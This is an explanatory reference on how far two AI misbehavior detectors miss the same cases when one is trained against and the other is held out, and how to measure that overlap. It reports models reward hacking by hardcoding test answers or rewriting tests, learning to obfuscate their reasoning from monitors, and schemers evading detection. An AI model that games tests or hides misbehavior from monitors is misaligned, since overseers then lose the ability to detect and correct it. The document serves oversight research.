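# Measuring error correlation between two AI misbehavior detectors

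## Why a second detector is held out of training, and what independence means

A misbehavior detector scores an AI system's output, reasoning or internal activations for signs of a specified kind of misbehavior, such as cheating on a task or lying to a user. Developers of large language models can use a detector in two ways. They can train against it, so that the model loses reward when the score indicates misbehavior, or they can leave it out of training and run it later to check the trained model. The AI safety group Aether Research expects that developers will often do both, training against some detectors and holding out others (*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, 2026).

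In the simplest setup, detector A provides the training signal and detector B is held out of training. B is useful only if it still catches misbehavior that A no longer catches, which depends on how much their errors overlap.

### Detectors and their errors

Programming tasks are convenient for studying detectors because cheating in code is easy to define. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming puzzles with a loophole. The model could redefine the function meant to test its code, and so collect the reward for a correct solution without having one. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the task's designers wanted. Aether Research used a simpler loophole. Its model could see the one test that would decide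 its reward, so it could hardcode the answer. If the test expected 7, for example, the model could write a function that returned 7.

Many detectors are language models. Wong and colleagues had a much larger model read each piece of code and rate its suspiciousness from 0 to 10. Such a detector can read just the final output or also the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that reading the chain of thought can catch far more misbehavior than reading actions and outputs alone, and that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor a stronger one, o3-mini, this way.

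Other detectors use activations instead of text. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes while producing an answer. The simplest such detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights chosen so that the sum is high for examples of cheating and low for examples of honest work.

A threshold determines which scores get flagged. With the threshold at 6, a solution that overwrites its tests and scores 8 is flagged, while one that does the same thing and scores 4 is missed. The miss rate is the share of true misbehavior that goes unflagged, so if 100 solutions cheat and the detector flags 80 of them, the miss rate is 20%. A false alarm is an honest solution that gets flagged, for example because it prints its own test results. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Wong and colleagues set their threshold to allow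 a false-alarm rate of 5%, or one honest solution in twenty.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen cheat scores higher than a randomly chosen honest solution, so 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Aether Research picked two language models as detectors. The weaker had an AUROC of 0.9, so it scores a hardcoded solution above an honest one about nine times in ten. The stronger had an AUROC of 0.99.

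### Why the detector used in training goes quiet

A model that loses reward whenever detector A flags it can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating in a way that A misses. A's scores fall in both cases, so they can't show which has happened. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay that is on balance favorable to training against detectors, accepts that a detector used in training shouldn't be expected to reveal misalignment in the finished model. *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on catching reward hacks during code generation, describes the same problem as a feedback loop in which optimization changes the behavior that the detector has to detect.

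*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen* (2026) reports an example of this. Qwen3-4B, trained against a detector that read its reasoning, ended up reward hacking at close to the maximum rate while the detector flagged almost nothing. Anyone relying on that detector alone would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Developers still have a reason to train against such a detector. Baker and colleagues found that adding one to the reward produced more capable and more aligned agents when optimization pressure was light. So training against A might fix the model or might hide the fault, and the developer needs something other than A to determine which.

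### MacDermott's calculation

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells an argument by Matt MacDermott that quantifies the difference between training against a test and only checking with it. Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an AI, and 10% of them yield an aligned model, one that really pursues what its developers intend. The developer also has an alignment test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, in that a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails will usually make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

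One strategy is validation. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, and runs the test. If the model fails, the developer discards it and starts again with another idea. Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 are aligned and 900 are not. The test passes 90 of the aligned models and 90 of the misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 90/180, or 50%, chance of being aligned.

The other strategy penalizes models during training for failing the test. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce this penalty. Each of the 810 misaligned models that would have failed needs only a small change to pass while remaining misaligned, and gradient descent makes that change. Nearly all the models then pass, so passing is almost no evidence of alignment, and the share of aligned models among those that pass stays at about 10%.

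The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% figure is a judgement about where gradient descent leads, and it holds only if training reaches a model that hides misbehavior more easily than one that behaves well. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects several experiments in which strong detectors, or a tight limit on how far training could move the model, produced honest models instead. The inputs are also generous. If 1% of ideas worked, and aligned models were twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the probability that a model that passed validation was aligned would be only about 2%.

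MacDermott's example has a single test. What follows, up to the end of the table, is this reference's own arithmetic for adding a second test, B, that is exactly as accurate as the first, A. Bayes' rule in odds form gives

odds of aligned to misaligned after passing both = (1/9) × [P(pass A | aligned) / P(pass A | misaligned)] × [P(pass B | aligned and passed A) / P(pass B | misaligned and passed A)].

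The middle factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which makes the odds even, the same 50% as before. B affects the odds only through the last factor, which B's accuracy alone does not determine.

If A and B are independent within each class, a misaligned model's passing A doesn't change its probability of passing B. The last factor is 9 again, the odds become 9 to 1, and a model that passes both is aligned with probability 90%. If B always repeats A's verdict, B adds no information, so the last factor is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. In an intermediate case, aligned models still pass B 90% of the time, but misaligned models that passed A also pass B 40% of the time. Of the original 1,000 models, 81 aligned and 36 misaligned ones then pass both tests, so a model that passes both is aligned with probability 81/117, or about 69%.

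The phrase "within each class" matters because any two decent tests agree on most models. Both pass most good models and fail most bad ones. That agreement is harmless, but it is a problem if the misaligned models that fool A also fool B.

The same calculation applies when a developer trains against A and keeps B as the check. After training, all the models pass A but only 10% are aligned, so the developer must rely on B alone to tell aligned models from misaligned ones.

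| Misaligned models that pass A and also pass B | Aligned share if A and B both only validate | Aligned share if the developer trains against A, then validates with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 90% | 50% |
| 40% | 69% | 20% |
| All (B repeats A) | 50% | 10% |

A second argument supports the same need. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sorts the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers and strong schemers. Schemers hide their misaligned aims, and the detector catches the weak ones but misses the strong ones. Suppose the shares are 60%, 30% and 10% (illustrative figures, not the post's own). If training only removes the weak schemers, strong schemers rise from 10% to about 14% of the possible models. To keep them at 10%, training must also raise the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers from 6 to 9.

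The post suggests building several detectors that seem uncorrelated, training against some, and evaluating with the rest. A commenter on the post objected that nobody can currently find enough uncorrelated detectors to do this.

### Two senses of independence

The last column of the table assumes that the 10% or 40% a developer could measure before training still applies to models changed by training against A. Those models may hide misbehavior in ways that no earlier model did, so B's record on earlier models may not apply to them.

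Two detectors, A and B, can be independent in two senses. They are statically independent if B catches existing misbehavior that A misses, and dynamically independent if B still works after a model is trained against A. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 post from Aether, similarly distinguishes two ways detectors can correlate: they can have the same blind spots, or they can degrade together when a developer optimizes against one of them.

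Two detectors could show static independence before training and still miss the same cheats afterward. Suppose A reads only the finished code and B reads the reasoning behind it. Before training, the model writes openly that it will overwrite the tests, so B catches nearly every cheat that A misses, and static independence looks excellent. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) showed that training against detectors that see only the output can still make the reasoning look safe. B could therefore stop catching cheats even though it never contributed to the reward. Conversely, A and B might both miss some rare kind of cheat, while the trick the model learns in training, such as adding a reassuring comment to the code, fools only A.

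Detector B can stop working in two ways. Aether Research calls a detector evaded when it gives misbehavior lower suspicion scores than before, so that a threshold set before training no longer catches it. A degraded detector has lost some of its ability to distinguish misbehavior from good behavior. Resetting the threshold can fix a detector that has only been evaded, but it can't restore the ability that a degraded detector has lost.

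A developer can measure static independence before training, using two detectors and a set of known cheats. Dynamic independence can be observed only after training, when the money has been spent and the model may already have learned to hide its cheating. It would therefore be useful to know whether static independence predicts dynamic independence. Aether Research's experiments examined only dynamic independence. In a footnote, Aether Research describes a relationship between the two as plausible but does not pursue it further.

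### The dispute over holding detectors out

People disagree about how much developers should rely on a held-out detector. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strictest position, that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the techniques used to see how the model got there, because those techniques are how people detect misbehavior. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all training optimizes some proxy for good behavior. Developers already do this with outputs, and Nanda saw no reason in principle not to do it with internals. Whether training on internals is safe depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

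Bronson Schoen replied in a comment that the core requirement is a held-out detector, and that the ban on training against internals was never the main point. A developer who trains against behavior can still check further upstream, in the chain of thought and then the internals. A developer who trains against the internals and then sees no more bad behavior has nothing further upstream to check, and the obvious possibility is that the behavior is still there but no longer detectable in the internals. Schoen also objected that AI companies assume a training method hides nothing until somebody shows that it does. Schoen thinks the companies should have to show that a detector they trust still works after training.

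Nanda replied that much depends on what "held out detector" means, because interpretability includes many techniques for studying a model's internals, and some may work when others break. If linear probes break, non-linear ones might be fine. If all probes break, activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) might still work. A probe for one concept might also survive damage to a probe for another. Nanda allowed that all of these techniques might turn out to be very fragile, but did not think that possibility was enough reason to rule out the research.

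Nanda's reply conjectures that detectors built on the same activations need not fail together, which is a claim about dynamic independence in the sense used above. Nanda offered this as a possibility rather than a finding, and it could well be right. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* gives it some support. A developer can hold out probes trained on different data or at different layers, and can train new ones after the main training ends. Detectors that read the chain of thought offer no such fallback, because they all lose the incriminating computation if it moves out of the text. However, Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Aether Research quotes with approval, demands that developers train on nothing "remotely similar" to the held-out test. Using two probes on the same network would seem to be in tension with that rule, though the rule doesn't specify how similar is too similar.

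Documented cases also support Schoen's worry about companies' habits. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to the oversight signal in training. One of the errors went unnoticed for a long time. During those runs, a detector that reads reasoning would have been only nominally held out, because the oversight signal had access to the same reasoning.

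Even Nanda distinguishes between ways of training against a model's internals, and is less troubled by training against a frozen probe, whose weights stay fixed throughout, than by retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. Each retraining lets the probe detect what the model has just learned to hide from it, and over many rounds this may push the model toward representations that no probe can read. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably still fit a fresh one to the finished model and use it as detector B, though Nanda says nobody yet knows whether that fresh probe would work.

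## Joint miss rates and conditional detection on known misbehavior

To measure static independence, a developer collects outputs known to be misbehavior, runs detectors A and B on each at their set thresholds, and records which detectors missed it. The misbehavior labels must come from a source other than the two detectors. For example, if a coding task has a planted loophole, running the code can show whether a solution cheated. If people review only the outputs that at least one detector flagged, they never count the cheating that both missed, and B will appear to catch everything that A misses.

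### The two-by-two table

Suppose a developer has 1,000 known cheats. A misses 100 of them, B misses 50, and 20 get past both. Those four numbers fix the whole table:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| A misses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The joint miss rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Researchers who combine classifiers call this quantity the double-fault measure. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, credit it to Giacinto and Roli, who used it in 2001 to select the least related classifiers from a pool.

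The conditional detection probability uses only the row of A's misses. B catches 80 of those 100 cheats, or 80%, compared with 95% of all cheats and nearly 97% of the ones that A catches. B is therefore less reliable on the cheats that A misses, which are the ones the developer keeps B to catch. A developer who trains against A and holds out B needs this 80% figure, not the probability that A catches a cheat B misses, which is 60% (30 of 50).

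If the two detectors missed cheats independently, B would miss 5% of A's 100 misses, which leaves 5 joint misses. The actual number is 20, so the ratio to independence is 4. (Some of that excess may arise simply because certain cheats are hard for any detector.)

The ratio is easy to explain but hard to compare between pairs, because its maximum depends on the miss rates. Here it can't exceed 10, because B has only 50 misses and so at most 50 can be joint. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), which studies AI agents doing triage rather than detecting misbehavior, reports real data with much higher error rates. Its two agents were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of 82,332 cases, and both were wrong on 13.4%, where independence predicts 3.8%. That ratio is 3.53, a little lower than the 4 above. Yet when the first agent was wrong, the second was also wrong about 69% of the time, compared with 20% for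 A and B.

The table should exclude honest outputs. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) defines error correlation separately for each true label, because two classifiers can err independently within each label and still have a pooled joint error rate that differs from the product of their pooled error rates. An earlier method by Platanios and colleagues did not account for this. For example, suppose two detectors each miss 20% of cheats and flag 2% of honest solutions, independently in both groups. On a half-and-half mix, each is wrong 11% of the time, and the product of their error rates is 1.2%. The true joint error rate is 2.0%, because nearly all the errors fall on the cheats, so the developer would see a dependence that doesn't exist within either group. If the second detector instead misses 2% of cheats and flags 20% of honest solutions, the product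 is still 1.2% but the true joint error rate drops to 0.4%, and pooling makes the pair look better than independent.

### Error correlation and its ceiling

Error correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to misses. Write 1 when a detector misses a cheat and 0 when it catches it, and let p1 and p2 be the miss rates of A and B. The product of the two entries equals 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance is therefore the joint miss rate minus p1·p2. A column of ones and zeros with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), and dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation ρ. Rearranged, this becomes

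joint miss rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2)).

The first term is the joint miss rate the two detectors would have if their misses were independent. The second is the excess from correlated misses. For A and B, the independent part is 0.5% and the excess is 1.5%. The square root is about 0.065, so ρ is 0.015/0.065, or about 0.23.

A correlation of 0.23 sounds low, but ρ could never have reached 1 here. Two detectors can have identical misses only if they have the same number of them. The Fréchet bounds give the range that the two miss rates allow:

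max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p1, p2).

With miss rates of 10% and 5%, the joint miss rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 5%, and the value under independence, 0.5%, is near the bottom of that range. At the upper bound, A misses everything that B misses, and ρ is about 0.69. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) divides ρ by this maximum to show how much of the possible excess overlap has occurred. For A and B the fraction is a third, since they have 15 excess joint misses out of a possible 45.

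The lower bound on the joint miss rate matters for weak detectors. If two detectors each miss 60% of cheats, at least 20% of cheats get past both, however differently the detectors work.

How correlated two detectors appear depends heavily on the statistic. Kuncheva and Whitaker also list Yule's Q, which runs from −1 to 1 like ρ. Q is the product of the two cells where the detectors agree minus the product of the two where they disagree, divided by the sum of the two products. For A and B that is (870×20 − 30×80)/(870×20 + 30×80), or 0.76. A claim that two detectors have "low correlation" is hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient it refers to and the maximum that coefficient could have reached.

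A detector whose errors are uncorrelated with A's can still catch fewer of A's misses than one whose errors are correlated. Suppose a third detector, C, misses 300 of the 1,000 cheats, including 30 of the 100 that A misses. A's and C's errors are then independent (ρ = 0), but C catches only 70% of A's misses. B catches 80%, so it is the better check on these cases even though its errors correlate with A's. For a fixed A, the joint miss rate equals A's miss rate times one minus the conditional detection probability, so those two measures always rank candidates in the same order. Ranking by ρ can give a different order, as it does here.

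Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten measures of diversity among classifiers and came to doubt that they help much in building real ensembles. In one of their examples, two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so a majority vote is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with a copy of the bad one makes the vote always wrong, yet both ensembles get the maximum score on an entropy-based measure of diversity. The double-fault measure is less prone to this problem because, as they note, it has a built-in link to accuracy.

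### How many misses the estimate rests on

The estimate of the conditional detection probability uses only the 100 cheats, out of a thousand, that A missed. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for 20 misses in 100 runs from about 13% to 29%, so B's true detection rate on A's misses could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. With the two overall miss rates fixed at 10% and 5%, that range corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.12 to 0.37. C catches 70 of the same 100, and the interval for its detection rate runs from 60% to 79%. This overlaps with B's, so the data leave some doubt about which of them is the better check.

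Smaller samples can make B look much better than it is. Suppose A misses only 10 known cheats and B catches all 10. If B's true conditional miss rate is m, it catches all 10 with probability (1 − m)^10, which doesn't fall to 5% until m reaches about 0.26. So a perfect record on 10 cases is still compatible, at one-sided 95% confidence, with B missing a quarter of what A misses.

To bring that limit below 5%, B would have to catch 59 out of 59 cheats that A missed. The better A is, the more known cheats the developer needs to find 59 that it missed. The developer needs about 590 if A misses 10% of cheats and about 5,900 if A misses 1%.

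These intervals also assume that each cheat is an independent draw, and known cheats often aren't. If 90 of A's 100 misses are the same trick applied to different puzzles, B has been tested on something closer to 11 independent cases than 100. Resampling whole tricks instead of single outputs would give a wider and more realistic interval. Gorbett and colleagues take a similar precaution by resampling models rather than model pairs, because many of their pairs share a model.

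### Thresholds and false-alarm budgets

Every number so far depends heavily on where the developer sets the two detectors' thresholds. For example, *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior by AI agents under pressure, includes a linear probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe catches 56.8% of falsifying runs when its threshold flags 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold flags 1%, so its miss rate rises from 43% to 81%.

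At the stricter setting, a second detector with the same miss rate could help only a little. Both detectors would miss at least 62% of cases, according to the Fréchet bound. Even if the second detector caught only cases that the first had missed, it would catch just 23% of them.

Changing the thresholds doesn't move all the measures in the same direction. Suppose the suspicion scores of A and B across the cheats follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve. A score correlation of about 0.51 then reproduces the table of 870, 30, 80 and 20. If the developer leaves the detectors alone and moves only their thresholds, the measures change as follows:

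| A misses | B misses | Joint miss rate | Share of A's misses that B catches | Ratio to independence | ρ | ρ divided by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 0.6% | 86% | 7.0 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 5% | 2.0% | 80% | 4.0 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 20% | 11.7% | 61% | 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Each row of the table allows fewer false alarms than the row above it. As the limit tightens, B catches a smaller share of what A misses and ρ rises, but the ratio to independence falls from 7 to 2, which on its own would look like an improvement. The detectors are the same in every row, so a developer who compares two pairs of detectors by ρ or by the ratio may only be comparing their thresholds.

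A detector can also achieve a high conditional detection probability by raising many false alarms. One that flags a random 80% of all outputs will catch 80% of A's misses, just as B does, and its errors will be perfectly independent of A's. But it is useless because it also flags 80% of honest outputs. Conditional detection probabilities are therefore comparable only between candidates for detector B with the same false-alarm rate, say 2% of honest outputs. A's false-alarm rate must be fixed too, because moving A's threshold changes which cheats count as A's misses. If the developer plans to run both detectors after training, the limit should apply to their combined false-alarm rate. Two detectors that each flag 2% of honest outputs will together flag between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

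### Accuracy or independence?

A pair of detectors can have few joint misses because each is accurate or because they fail on different cases. Gorbett and colleagues used the identity above to separate these two explanations. They asked 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, to judge whether fixed claims from five datasets, such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two", were true. The task did not involve detecting misbehavior, but the same arithmetic applies if accepting a false claim counts as a miss. The joint miss rate is then the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept.

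The researchers used each model to score the claims in two ways. The first used the model's text answer, measured as the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second used a linear probe on the model's final-layer activations. They tried both a mass-mean probe, which uses the direction between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe, which is a fitted linear classifier.

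At the models' own thresholds, pairs of text answers jointly accepted 30.2% of the false claims. Much of that came from a bias toward answering yes. The researchers therefore moved each model's text threshold until it accepted claims as often as that model's probe did, and the joint error rate fell to 13.3%, against 9.1% for mass-mean probes. Without this matching, the text answers would have appeared to share more than three times as many errors as the probes. Splitting the matched figures into the two terms of the identity gives:

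| | Independent part | Part due to correlation | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers, matched to mass-mean probes | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Text answers, matched to logistic probes | 10.5% | 4.0% | 14.5% |
| Logistic probes | 4.6% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the independent part. The probes erred less often than the text answers, but their errors were at least as correlated. The error correlation was 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for the matched text answers, a difference small enough to be chance. The correlation for logistic probes was 0.12 higher than for text, which is probably not chance. Comparing two probes' verdicts exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. The figure for the invented detectors A and B is 60%.

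The comparison isn't quite even, because only the probes were trained on labeled claims. Both probes in a pair also learned from the same claims, which could have taught them the same mistakes. Refitting the two probes on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation between logistic probes by about 0.04 and left the joint error rate unchanged. A bigger limitation for developers is that the study compares pairs of text answers with pairs of probes, while a developer who trains against a text-reading detector and holds out a probe has one of each. The result counts against assuming that using activations automatically makes errors independent, but the study didn't test that mixed pair.

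Another common idea is to take the second detector from a different model family, for example by checking a Llama-based detector with a Qwen-based one. In the same experiments, pairing across families rather than within them lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with mass-mean probes and from 0.42 to 0.35 with logistic probes. The joint error rate barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with logistic probes.

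Part of the explanation is a confound. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the three larger families, which removed the accuracy gap. With mass-mean probes, the correlation still fell from 0.36 in same-family pairs to about 0.30 in cross-family pairs, and joint errors again fell, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, joint errors stayed at 8.4%. These changes are small because the square-root factor in the identity is about 0.17 at error rates near 21%, so lowering ρ by 0.07 reduces joint error by only about 1.2 percentage points. Joint error for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

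The least correlated pair could have a much higher joint miss rate than the best pair. On the dataset of simple factual statements, the least correlated pair jointly accepted 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. As in the detector C example, the least correlated pairs tended to contain weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of making different ones.

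The researchers advise measuring accuracy and shared error directly on data resembling deployment. For cases where labels are missing, they offer a lower bound on joint errors that doesn't require them. They also warn that their claims come from fixed datasets, and that errors may correlate more when one model judges text written by another. Misbehavior detectors judge such text, so the correlations of 0.25 to 0.4 may well understate how much their errors correlate.

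### Three or more detectors

The miss rates and ρ determine the joint miss rate of two detectors exactly, through the identity. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more detectors, the miss rates and all the pairwise correlations don't determine the rate at which all of them miss. A developer who holds out several detectors and computes ρ for every pair therefore can't conclude from low values alone that at least one detector in the set will catch whatever A misses.

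Chen's proof uses a small example, which translates easily into detectors. Three detectors each miss 200 of 400 cheats, and every pair jointly misses 100. That is exactly what independence predicts for a pair, so every pairwise correlation is zero. At least two different patterns of misses fit those facts:

| Detectors that miss the cheat | Cheats in pattern 1 | Cheats in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
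| None | 100 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 300 |
| Exactly two | 300 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 100 |

(The cheats in the middle rows divide evenly among the detectors, or among the pairs.) No cheats get past all three detectors in pattern 1, but a quarter do in pattern 2, which is twice what full independence would give. No pairwise statistic can tell the patterns apart, because three detectors have eight possible combinations of catch and miss, and the individual and pairwise miss rates, together with the total, give only seven equations.

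Chen also measured how far pairwise correlations fall short of predicting joint failures, again on question answering rather than misbehavior detection. On 330 competition math problems, all 67 language models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). To test whether pairwise correlations could have predicted that rate, Chen used a statistical model in which each AI has a hidden, normally distributed score on each problem and fails when the score falls below a threshold.

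That model uses the correlation between the detectors' hidden scores, whereas ρ is the Pearson correlation between their yes-or-no outcomes in the two-by-two table. The tetrachoric correlation estimates the score correlation by finding the value that would reproduce the table if a threshold turned each score into a yes or no. Thresholding discards information, so ρ is usually closer to zero. For A and B, the tetrachoric correlation is about 0.51, the value used in the threshold table above, while ρ is 0.23. If the detectors output suspicion scores, the developer can compute the correlation directly from those scores without assuming that they are normally distributed.

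Using the Pearson correlation where the hidden-score model needs the tetrachoric one can greatly overstate the excess of joint failures, as happened in an earlier version of Chen's analysis. With the average Pearson correlation, 0.53, the hidden-score model predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 0.16% of problems. The observed rate, 5.2%, was 32 times as high. With the average tetrachoric correlation, 0.78, the prediction is 2.1%, and the observed rate is about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Giving each pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

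Chen attributes the remaining gap to a common mode, meaning that every model fails on some of the same problems. As a simple example with detectors, suppose they all miss the same 3% of cheats, and each independently misses 10% of the rest. Two detectors then jointly miss about 4%, and five miss 3.0%. Adding more detectors can't bring the rate below 3%, whereas the hidden-score model, fitted to the same pairs, predicts that it will keep falling toward zero. In Chen's data, there was no underestimate for two models, but it grew steadily with the size of the pool. The underestimate may be fairly small for a developer with three or four detectors, but the only way to know is to count the cheats that all of them miss.

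That count will usually be low, so it needs a confidence interval. Seventeen joint failures in 330 problems give a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but the true joint failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. When Chen asked 18 of the stronger models 79 questions from the same set without the answer options, all 18 failed on 10 of them. One reason for the difference is that some model in a large pool is likely to guess a multiple-choice answer correctly. A detector has only two options, to flag or not, so a large pool of noisy detectors would also catch some cheats by luck while flagging a lot of honest work. The joint miss rate of a set of detectors therefore needs to be measured at a fixed false-alarm budget for the whole set, just as a single candidate for detector B needs its own budget.

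## Separating shared difficulty from shared error

Detectors A and B in the earlier example jointly missed 20 of 1,000 cheats, compared with the 5 expected if their misses were independent. There are two possible reasons for the extra 15. Some cheats may be hard for most detectors to catch, in which case replacing B with another detector of the same skill won't help. Or A and B may share a mistake, perhaps because both learned from the same labeled examples, in which case a developer can fix the problem by replacing B with a detector built differently.

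### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the programs run side by side and vote on the output. If two programs each failed once in 1,000 runs, and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million runs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why failures should not be expected to be independent, even when the teams work in isolation.

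Their model gives every input x a difficulty θ(x), which is the share of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on x. For detectors, x is a cheat and θ(x) is the share of possible detectors that would miss it. Two detectors picked independently both miss x with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)² over all cheats. Since a variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average,

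joint miss rate = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

If the detectors' misses were independent overall, the rate at which both miss would equal the square of the average miss rate. Variance in difficulty adds to that rate. So even detectors that are independent on each cheat will miss together more often than their miss rates suggest, unless every cheat is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of cheats are easy and each detector misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each detector misses 55% of them. Suppose also that the detectors' errors are independent within each group. Each detector then misses 10% of all cheats, and both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent overall. The difference of 2.25 percentage points equals the variance in difficulty, measured as a cheat's probability of being missed. Hard cheats make up 10% of the total but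 55% of what one detector misses, so the other detector catches only 67.5% of those misses instead of its usual 90%. The error correlation is 0.25, all of it due to shared difficulty.

The excess over independence can be far larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a toy example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the remaining 1% often do. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate under independence. So two detectors with very low miss rates aren't especially likely to miss independently. If their few misses all fall on the same small set of hard cheats, they will miss together many times more often than independence predicts.

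The formula describes an average over all the pairs a developer might have built. As Eckhardt and Lee note, a particular pair can fail on entirely different inputs even if the formula predicts independence on average. Difficulty also depends on how people build the detectors. If every detector in the population learned from the same flawed labels, the mislabeled cheats would have a high θ and would count as hard under the model. Apparent difficulty within one population of detectors can therefore be a shared mistake when that population is compared with a wider one.

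### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random test cases. A version failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

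Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those cases eight versions failed at once. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 joint failures, roughly a tenth of the number observed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

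About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and the common faults appeared at both universities. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper that revisits the idea for AI-written code, attributes such coincidences to shared training, programming languages and reference materials. Knight and Leveson offered two other explanations. Some parts of the problem may be harder than the rest, or ordinary testing may remove the unique faults and leave the common ones. A developer who tunes two detectors until each catches its obvious misses could easily produce the second effect.

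A shared mistake doesn't always lead to many joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong results when numbers have limited precision. This made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one of them failed on the same case only eight times because of it. Another shared mistake was overlooking one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. It made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did. A developer who knows that two detectors share a flaw therefore still has to count how many cheats get past both.

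The experiment used students, one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere. Having several versions still helped. Littlewood and colleagues point out that trios deciding by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some trios were less reliable than some single versions.

### Detectors that find different cases hard

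Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to programs that teams write using deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

joint miss rate = (average θ for A) × (average θ for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. If the cheats that are hard for A are easy for B, fewer cheats will get past both detectors than if their errors were independent.

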